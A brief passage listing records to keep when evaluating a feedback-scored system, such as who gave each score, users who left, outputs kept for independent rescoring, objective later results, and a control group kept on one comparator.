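- who gave each score, what contact they had already had with the system, and whether they chose to use it;
- users who stopped giving feedback or left, with the dates;
- the outputs themselves, so that people whom the system has not influenced can score them again;
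- later results that don't depend on anyone's opinion, such as faults that reappear after a repair;
- the results of a small group of customers or copies of the code base that stayed with one comparator from the start.
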